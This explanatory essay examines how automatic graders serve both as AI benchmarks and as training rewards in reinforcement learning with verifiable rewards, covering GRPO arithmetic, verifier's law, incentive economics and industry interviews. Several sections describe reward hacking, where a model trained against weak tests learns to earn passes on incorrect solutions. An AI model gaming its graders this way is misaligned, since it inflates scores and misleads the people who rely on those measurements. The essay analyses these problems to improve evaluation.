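# When AI benchmarks and training rewards use the same automatic graders

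## How one automatic grader can both test a model and train it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress. Many benchmarks use an automatic grader, or verifier, which is a program that scores a model's output without human judgment, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with an answer key. These programs are fast, cost little to run, and can grade millions of answers.

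Automatic graders are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic grader, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as training on "automatically checkable" signals, as opposed to the older practice of training against a model of human preferences.

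So the same program can both test a model and train it. If laboratories train models on tasks that programs can grade, and benchmarks use the same kinds of tasks, reported progress may outpace progress on everything else. The size of that gap depends partly on what a graded task looks like.

### What a graded task consists of

Grading is simple in mathematics, where each item has a question and a reference answer, usually a number or a short expression. The model may write pages of working, but the grader extracts only the final answer and compares it with the reference. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a matching answer earned a reward of 1, even if the working was faulty, and anything else earned 0.

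Coding items need more machinery. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 of them from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Behind each item is a real episode: somebody reported a problem (an "issue"), and a developer changed the project's repository, its stock of code, to fix it, adding or altering tests along the way. The model gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. The grader then runs two sets of tests:

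- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place. They check that the change solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the change has not broken something else.

The model never sees the tests but must pass all of them. The median item has 51 tests that only check whether existing behaviour still works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 items that professional developers had screened, includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on that text and checks that it returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. The old code crashes, so it fails the test. Any repair that returns the right expression passes, whether or not it resembles the developer's.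 This item is unusually clean, and many others have worse tests.

Building SWE-bench largely meant finding work that a program could grade. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that touched the test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any change that didn't make at least one failing test pass. About one in forty of the original changes remained. They wrote that a benchmark task has to be hard for models but "easy to verify". These filters exclude choices between two designs and bugs for which nobody wrote a test.

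DeepSeek filtered its training data in much the same way. The company collected 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning and left out proofs, because their correctness is difficult to determine. (Proofs in a formal language are another matter, since a proof checker can grade them.)

During reinforcement learning, a model practises in an RL environment, which consists of the tasks, the tools the model can use, the surroundings in which it uses them (such as files or a simulated website) and the grader. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain surveyed the young industry that builds these environments. Their first example is a repository with a bug to fix and tests that must pass, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. They explain that a single environment of this kind can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to produce worked examples for a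 model to imitate. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) divides the data of SWE-bench into a task context (the issue, the code and the reference fix) and a "gym environment" (a working copy of the project with its test commands and scoring scripts). Anyone who downloads the benchmark therefore has most of what they need to train a model on tasks of that form.

Testing and training differ in how they use the grader's scores. In a benchmark run, someone averages the scores and publishes the result, whereas in training an algorithm uses each score to change the model.

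### One training step, with numbers

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a convenient example because its arithmetic is simple. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at one bug fix. Two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1; six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation:

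- for each pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two passing attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers it for every token in the six failed attempts, with a weight of 0.58. Two other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes in one update and how far it drifts from a reference copy of itself.

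For a pass rate of *p*, each pass gets an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failure gets −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). A pass therefore gets a larger advantage when passes are rare. A single pass among 8 attempts gets +2.65, whereas each of 7 passes among 8 gets +0.38. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives these formulas for the ideal case in which sound reasoning always yields the right answer and unsound reasoning never does.

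If all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. Environment builders therefore look for tasks that the current model solves sometimes but not always. Benchmark builders want very similar tasks, because an item that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to rank them. Both groups look for gradable tasks near the limit of what current models can do.

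The grader gives each attempt a single number, and GRPO in this form applies it to the whole attempt. A fix that passes because the tests missed its flaw gets the same +1.73 as one that passes because it is correct.

The grader has to be a program because training involves so many attempts. For R1-Zero, the version of its model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts.

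### Where the method came from

Researchers had rewarded models for correct mathematical answers before 2024, but the current wave began with OpenAI's o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which OpenAI published in September 2024, reported that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length before answering. According to Barber and Denain, the training used mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. When OpenAI had people compare an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks.

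The name RLVR first appeared two months later, in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from an open project of the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* took the usual recipe for training on human preferences and replaced the preference model with a checking function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. A quarter of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and another quarter were those of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The rest were instructions with checkable constraints of the kind that the benchmark IFEval tests. For GSM8K, the team also added the worked examples that the standard evaluation puts before each question, and for MATH they decided correctness with the evaluation's own answer-matching logic. They then tested the model on all three benchmarks. Scores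 rose on each, though the team warned that a higher average across all their evaluations was "not guaranteed".

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made the method famous. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A year earlier, DeepSeekMath had used a learned reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. DeepSeek dropped it for R1's reasoning tasks after observing that long training against such networks leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. R1's coding data included 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues, graded by unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code). SWE-bench uses essentially the same kind of task, and DeepSeek then evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks. By the end of 2025, the developers of Qwen3-Coder,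 GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 had also used test results as rewards for software tasks, according to *SWE-RM* (2025).

### The loop

Put together, these practices form a cycle with four steps:

1. Researchers turn a kind of work that a program can grade into a benchmark.
2. Laboratories train models on similar tasks with similar graders.
3. Scores rise until the benchmark no longer separates the best models.
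4. Researchers replace it with a harder benchmark that a program can also grade.

By the time o1 appeared, math benchmarks had already gone through one cycle of testing, training and replacement. GSM8K and MATH were standard tests, and DeepSeekMath and other projects trained models on similar questions. In announcing o1, OpenAI wrote that the best models now did so well on both tests that the scores no longer distinguished them. OpenAI turned to AIME, which is harder and also has final answers that a grader can match.

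In the original paper on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items. Researchers soon built training sets of the same form. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released 2,438 tasks, each with a codebase that runs, unit tests and a written description. Training on them raised scores on two SWE-bench test sets by up to 19 percentage points. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists the successors, including a collection that plants artificial bugs in real code to make tens of thousands of tasks. The largest on its list is *SWE-Universe* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team turned GitHub changes into 807,693 gradable environments, about 1,600 for every item in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen applied the technique to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

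The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks but also draws them from the history of code repositories and grades them with tests. The leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

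This chronology fits the loop but doesn't prove that training on look-alike tasks drove the scores. Models also improved for other reasons over the same years. OpenAI dropped both coding benchmarks because of faulty items and, for SWE-bench Verified, leaked solutions, which is not quite the same as exhaustion. The fourth step is also not inevitable. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it also pointed to GDPval, a benchmark with tasks from professionals and trained human graders.

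The same grader can be used for training and testing without any test items leaking into the training data. Alongside SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples from 37 repositories, making sure that none of these repositories appeared in the test. Lambert and colleagues rewarded their model on GSM8K's training questions and tested it on different ones. In both cases training and test share a type of task, and in the second they also share a way of grading. The thesis concerns this overlap, so it would hold even if every laboratory kept every test item out of its training data.

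Measured progress could then outrun broader progress in several ways, which need separate names because the evidence for each is different:

- The domain gap is the difference between true improvement in gradable domains and true improvement elsewhere. A gradable domain is a kind of work whose results a cheap automatic grader can score, such as competition mathematics or well-specified coding. Every individual score may be honest here; the error lies in reading an average of them as progress in general. Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks of a kind the model was not trained on, can narrow the gap.
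- The grader gap is the part of a score gain that the automatic grader credits but a competent human reviewer would not.
- The exposure gain is the part of a score gain that comes from having met the test items, or near copies of them, in training. Most of the literature calls this contamination.

A natural check is a held-out test, one whose items and grader played no part in training or in choosing between models. Tülu 3's GSM8K result does not meet this standard. GSM8K's test questions were not among the model's reinforcement-learning prompts, but Lambert and colleagues rewarded the model with the same kind of answer matching and picked the final version by its scores on a development suite that included GSM8K. They also kept a second suite of benchmarks whose scores they did not examine during development, but nearly all of those also graded by matching answers or running checks.

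## Theoretical reasons to expect uneven progress and inflated scores

AI researchers and economists each give a reason to doubt that the domain gap, the grader gap and the exposure gain are all zero. All three would be zero if training on gradable tasks improved a model just as much at everything else, the graders were accurate, and the test items stayed out of the training data. The AI researchers' reason is that models learn fastest where a program can check their work. The economists' reason comes from decades of studying what happens when an employer pays for only the measurable part of a job.

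### Verifier's law

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of such tasks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, along with examples of tasks that take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

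Wei's "verifier's law" has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Verifiability means five things:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
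- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The law should hold mostly because neural networks learn through many small updates, and these conditions let a laboratory make many of them, with a lot of information in each. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run needed about 5.3 million graded attempts. If an expert had spent five minutes on each, the grading would have taken about 440,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work for one person.

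Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition because each item is simply right or wrong, but averaging over many items still gives a continuous score. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and he thinks that benchmarks that don't "would struggle to become popular". This matters to the thesis at least as much as the law does, because if the same four properties make a task good for both training and benchmarking, benchmarks will cluster on the tasks where training works best, even if no laboratory ever aims at a benchmark.

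The overlap is sometimes harmless. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them with a program and searches for better ones. One typical problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Training and testing are the same thing here, which is fine because people want the answer itself. A shared grader misleads people only when they treat the score as evidence about other tasks.

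### Karpathy's conditions for practice

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view from the history of computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of automation was whether somebody could write down the steps. Typing and bookkeeping were easy to automate because programmers could specify them. With neural networks, a programmer specifies an objective and training searches for a program that meets it. The best predictor is now whether a model can practise the task, which requires an environment that is:

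- resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt
- efficient, so that it can make many attempts
- rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

Karpathy thinks models may still improve at other work, but only through generalisation ("fingers crossed") or weaker methods such as imitation. The result is a "jagged" frontier, with mathematics and code far ahead of creative and strategic work.

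Unlike Karpathy's list, Wei's doesn't mention resetting, which matters because some tasks can't be repeated from the same starting point. A company, for example, can't reorganise itself a thousand times to see which plan works best. Karpathy's list, in turn, has no condition about whether the reward tracks what people want. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable quantity is the time people spend watching videos, which a program can measure even though viewers may not be glad to have watched more. So an environment can meet all three of Karpathy's conditions and still produce a large grader gap. Wei's low-noise condition excludes this in principle, but few real graders meet it fully.

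### Could evidence refute the law?

Part of verifier's law is nearly true by definition, because Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment. If "verifiable" just means "suitable for reinforcement learning", the claim that reinforcement learning works better on verifiable tasks is not an empirical finding. The law's prediction that AI will solve every easily verified task that is possible to solve is also hard to disprove, because whenever AI fails at such a task, a defender of the law can reply that it wasn't possible to solve.

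Alperen Keles tests the idea on prime factorisation. Prime factors are easy to check by multiplying them together. But a wrong guess doesn't show how far off it is, and nobody has published a fast way to factor very large numbers on a non-quantum computer. In chess or programming, comparing two attempts shows something about what works. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real condition.

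Wei's continuous-reward condition already suggests this, but averaging many pass-or-fail results doesn't help when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO then learns nothing from the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses complexity theory to make the related point that a task can have exactly one right output for every input and still be computationally intractable.

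Whether a task looks verifiable also depends on how good models already are at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at models' attempts to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed a yes-or-no test until GPT-5, although the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards, because the attempts were too poor for a grader to tell them apart. So when people classify tasks after the fact, the ones models do well will look verifiable partly because models do them well.

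How easily a task can be verified also depends on preparation. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that come with their own tests from problems that a program can check only with "privileged information", such as an answer key. Competition mathematics needs the key, because checking a final answer without it is almost as hard as finding one. Wei similarly observes that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance.

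Some of that work is now automatic. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes graders for agent tasks that lack them. On four benchmarks, its graders agreed with the official verdicts more closely than those of seven simpler systems did. So which domains can be graded depends on the effort people have put into making tasks checkable, as well as on the nature of the tasks.

Some work will remain hard to grade automatically despite this effort. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no deterministic grader can be perfect where people disagree about the right answer. If 70 of 100 competent readers like the ending of a story and 30 don't, any single verdict from a program will contradict some of them. Other work can be checked, but doing so is expensive. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares the usual split between easy- and hard-to-verify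 tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group contains many different kinds. One reader replied that AI would probably take over the tasks that are only expensive to verify much sooner than the rest.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weak because, if benchmark builders select for verifiability, as Wei says they do, there are hardly any popular hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare against.

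A fair test would rate tasks for verifiability before training and count a task as possible if some people can do it. It would then compare tasks that people find equally hard and give a model equal amounts of training on each kind. Equal training is important because laboratories may simply spend more on gradable tasks. Two results would count against the law:

- models improve just as fast on the tasks that are hard to check
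- models stall, despite heavy training, on easily checked tasks that people manage.

The necessary measurements are feasible. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models both solve tasks and check solutions. Models mostly checked well on the same tasks they solved well, but AIME, GSM8K, Sudoku and the logic problem 3SAT were easier to check than their solving rates would suggest. But a link between checkability and performance wouldn't prove that training caused the link, since easy checking also helps a model while it is solving a task.

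Without the escape clause, the law is a reasonable forecast that progress will be faster in gradable domains. It doesn't predict how much faster, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the gap between domains.

### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a school that pays teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, they describe a human case of the exposure gain, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

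In the two-task version of the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the test is free of random error, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₂₂ measures how steeply the cost of teaching thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much the cost of effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and the result depends on whether it is positive or negative.

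If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, for instance because they compete for the same hours. A bonus for basic skills then draws effort away from thinking skills, so the school should lower it. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. Work on basic skills then makes thinking skills easier to teach, so the school should raise the bonus. If the other three quantities are all 1, the best bonus is 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5, 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, and zero when C₁₂ is 1.

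Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best not to reward performance on a task even when it can be measured well. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder must divide effort between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, the job is worthless without them, and the builder will do some work without a bonus. The best contract is then a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality.

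This model applies to AI in two ways. The "worker" can be a laboratory, whose investors and customers compare benchmark scores. Its spending on different abilities is a clear case of substitution, because money spent on coding environments can't also pay experts to grade legal memos. The main counterweight is that customers may notice poor work that no benchmark detects.

The "worker" can also be the model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a model has a finite amount of effort and that the evaluation covers only some of the many dimensions of quality. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. A measured dimension has a weight of λr + (1−λ)w, where r is its weight in the reward and w is its true importance. An unmeasured dimension has a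 weight of only (1−λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the model puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than is ideal.

For example, if two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, with λ = 0.5 and both r and w equal to 1, the measured dimension has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the best-scoring split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights. Out of 100 units of effort, the measured dimension gets 80 and the unmeasured one 20, instead of the ideal 50 each.

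But the theorem compares the model with an ideal, not with an earlier model, so a model can improve on every dimension even if its training is lopsided. If the budget grows to 400 units, for example, the unmeasured dimension gets 80, which is more than its ideal share of the old budget.

The fixed budget also makes the dimensions substitutes by assumption. Wang and Huang accept that an unmeasured dimension can "free-ride" on a measured one if the two are correlated, but argue that this only softens the distortion. The AI equivalent is transfer. If practice in mathematics teaches a model to plan and catch its own errors, its legal memos may improve too, without extra effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ would then be negative, and rewarding gradable work would be good policy. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines substitutes as tasks where effort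 on one raises the cost of effort on another. Experiments would have to show whether training tasks behave this way.

Wang and Huang expect the distortion to grow as models gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless the resources for evaluation grow with the square of the number of tools, the share of interactions they cover shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang dismiss testing only the end result because one score conveys one dimension of feedback. That seems too quick, since such a test catches any interaction that spoils the end result. It misses interactions that do other damage, such as creating a security hole in a program that works.

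### The measurability gap

Dissatisfied customers are a counterweight only if they can judge what they buy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) doubt that customers always can. They define "agent measurability" as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than the human wage, and "human measurability" as the share whose results people can check for less than the check is worth to them. The "measurability gap" is agent measurability minus human measurability. If AI can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

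Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of checking it to widen. Computing power lowers the cost of automation, but checking needs scarce experts and often a long wait. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while it may take years to find out that a venture-capital investment was bad.

The measurability gap differs from the domain gap in that it describes what people can afford to check, not how good the work is. It matters here because inflated scores can persist longer where buyers can't detect the inflation. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much work goes unchecked. Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, so the gap is zero. If only 40% of tasks are in both groups, AI can still do another 20% that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues' separate "verifiable share" is more useful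 because it counts the overlap.

### Unevenness without graders

An AI model's performance can be uneven even when its benchmarks and training rewards don't share a grader. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) places all tasks along a line. The AI model has the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is small near one of those points and largest in the middle of a gap.

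Gans compares this to a bridge with equal numbers of firm 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the full model, where points are placed randomly, the gap around a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that weights every gap equally therefore shows only half the error that users meet. A larger model has more known points, which shortens all the gaps but leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

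Gans's model doesn't involve reinforcement learning, yet it can account for surprising failures next to impressive successes and for benchmarks that look better than everyday use, so neither pattern alone is evidence of the loop. The model doesn't explain why the strong areas should be mathematics and code, because it assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere. Gans notes that a natural extension would let the density vary. Verifier's law would then explain the variation, since training adds more points where graders exist.

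*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) suggests another source of unevenness. In its experiment, a network was trained on a small task that depends on a simpler one. The network learned the simpler task unevenly, which explained some of its failures but not all.

### Adding up the gaps

A simple formula shows how the domain gap, the grader gap and the exposure gain combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from any study. Let *v* be the gradable share of all work, *g* the true gain on gradable work and *u* the true gain on the rest. The true average gain is

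G = *v*·*g* + (1−*v*)·*u*

Benchmarks that contain only gradable work show the true gain there plus the grader gap *p* and the exposure gain *e*:

m = *g* + *p* + *e*

Subtracting one from the other gives the inflation, meaning the amount by which the benchmarks exceed the true average gain:

m − G = (1−*v*)(*g*−*u*) + *p* + *e*

Suppose that 30% of work is gradable, and that a new model truly gains 40 points there and 10 points elsewhere. The grader gap is 10 points and the exposure gain 5. The benchmarks show a gain of 55, while the true average gain is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19. The inflation is 36 points: 21 from the domain gap, 10 from the grader and 5 from exposure. Other assumptions give quite different results:

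| Case | Benchmark gain (m) | True average gain (G) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 55 | 19 | 36 |
| Strong transfer (*u* = 30) | 55 | 33 | 22 |
| Perfect grader, no exposure (*p* = *e* = 0) | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| Over-strict grader, no exposure (*p* = −4, *e* = 0) | 36 | 19 | 17 |

In the original example, perfect graders and fresh test items would remove less than half of the inflation and leave the domain gap, which is the largest part. The domain gap is also the hardest part to estimate, because *u* is the gain on tasks that no simple program can grade.

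The formula is a simplification. The value of *v* depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages, and ten points on a coding test may not be equivalent to ten points on an essay. A memorised solution that passes only because of a weak test could belong to *p* or to *e*, but should be counted under only one.

### Why sharing the grader matters

The grader gap can be negative, as in the table's last row, because flawed tests also reject good work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and the usual causes were language, formatting and notation. Suppose a grader always rejects 10% of correct solutions, and a model improves from 20 correct solutions in 100 to 60. The model's score rises from 18 to 54, so the measured gain is 36, the true gain is 40, and *p* is −4.

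A constant rate of wrong passes has the same effect. A grader that always passes 10% of incorrect solutions would score the first model at 28 (20 correct and 8 wrong passes) and the second at 64 (60 correct and 4 wrong passes), again a gain of 36 instead of the true 40. In Gupta and Joshi's model, when error rates are fixed, the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by 1 minus the rate of wrong passes minus the rate of wrong rejections. A lenient grader with fixed error rates thus overstates how good each model is but understates the progress between them, and grader errors can inflate progress only if their rates change.

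Training a model against a grader can increase the share of incorrect solutions that the grader passes. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the grader wrongly passes 10% of the other 50, the model scores 55. When the model is then trained with the same grader, a wrong pass earns the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes both more likely. If the share of wrong passes rises to 40%, the grader passes 20 incorrect solutions and the score becomes 70. The model still solves 50 tasks, so the 15-point improvement comes entirely from additional wrong passes.

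Suppose a second grader, which played no part in training, also wrongly passes 10% of incorrect solutions, but its errors are independent of the first grader's. It would pass about 5 of the 50 incorrect solutions and still give a score of about 55, because the flaws the model learned to exploit don't help against it. The comparison works only if the errors are independent, which is difficult to arrange. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading AI models acting as judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. Programs and AI-written graders may make a better pair. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Veritas* found that its generated graders mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones.

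The jump from 10% to 40% is an assumption, and real training doesn't always produce such a jump. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with training on a stricter set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching improvement on the stricter held-out tests. But Gupta and Joshi report that incorrect programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the weak tests raised the score without increasingly exaggerating the model's progress. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might exploit more flaws in the tests.

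*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, suggests reporting the difference as a ratio, the gain on a separate panel of graders divided by the gain on the grader used in training. In the example of the 50 solved tasks, the score rises by 15 points on the training grader but not at all on the second grader, so the ratio is 0. If the score had risen by 15 points on both, the ratio would be 1.

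A ratio of 1 would still not show that the model had become more capable in general. A correct answer memorised from the training data passes every accurate grader, so detecting the exposure gain requires new test items. A second program that grades the same coding tasks also does not measure the model's performance on legal memos.

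## What interviews and documents show about how laboratories use benchmarks and environments

Verifier's law and the economics of measured work both predict that laboratories will concentrate on tasks a program can grade. Laboratories publish little about what they train on, so much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them environments. For their early 2026 study, Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine others. The 18 worked at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and "neolabs" (newer model developers).

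### What laboratories buy

Laboratories mostly want environments for training. An employee of one start-up guessed that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The guess covers only that company's orders, but a large ratio is plausible because training needs far more tasks than a benchmark does. Some laboratories also collect successful attempts at tasks and train a model to imitate them. One founder said this method appeals more to laboratories that trail the leaders, since reinforcement learning is hard to run at large scale.

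Sellers often don't know what a laboratory does with an environment. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used their purchases for reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what laboratories ask for, but not of what went into any particular model.

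Barber and Denain collected these prices:

- a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a very complex software task occasionally $20,000
- a copy of a website costs about $20,000
- a detailed copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000
- a contract often runs to six or seven figures per quarter.

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Nobody has published what Anthropic actually spent. Even $1 billion is small next to the roughly $19 billion that one projection had OpenAI spending on computing power for research and development in 2026.

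Computing costs give laboratories a reason to care about grader quality. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. If the grader is broken, the laboratory wastes that money as well as the purchase price. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Market pressure therefore helps to narrow the grader gap, but only by removing flaws that somebody notices.

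Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a seller can earn about the same by selling shared rights to four or five laboratories. When that happens, several companies' models train on the same tasks, so a simultaneous rise in their scores is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks.

Laboratories also specify how hard the tasks should be. Several interviewees wanted the current model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. GRPO needs at least one pass, and a model with a 2% pass rate has only a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of getting one in 8 attempts, but a 73% chance in 64. One researcher would still include some tasks that the model never passes, because they may become learnable later in training. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a laboratory might discard it and move on to harder ones,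 so training tasks, like benchmarks, get used up as models improve.

The first environments covered mathematics and coding. Demand for mathematics may be shrinking, and one founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to write but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Coding remains in high demand, though buyers increasingly want more than a bug and some tests. Newer environments include the issue tracker and code editor that a programmer would use. The main new area is office work, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. A founder who expected this area to "explode" said that laboratories concentrate on what is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and that office workflows are both.

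This is the most direct testimony for the thesis in the interviews, but the founder named two criteria. Ease of grading alone can't explain the order, because a sudoku is easier to grade than a pivot table. The founder may also benefit from talk of a boom. Laboratories may not be aiming at public benchmarks, either. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, assumed that companies with budgets of tens of billions of dollars rely on large internal test suites and don't closely follow every public score.

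### Training sets on the pattern of benchmarks

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best people to build environments are probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used". Some creators of such benchmarks in software engineering have also built environments.

Pan and colleagues built the training set SWE-Gym with SWE-bench's own scripts. One script turned GitHub issues into tasks, and another checked that the developer's fix passed more tests than the old code did. They used 11 repositories that SWE-bench doesn't contain and spent about 200 hours of human work getting the old versions of the code to run.

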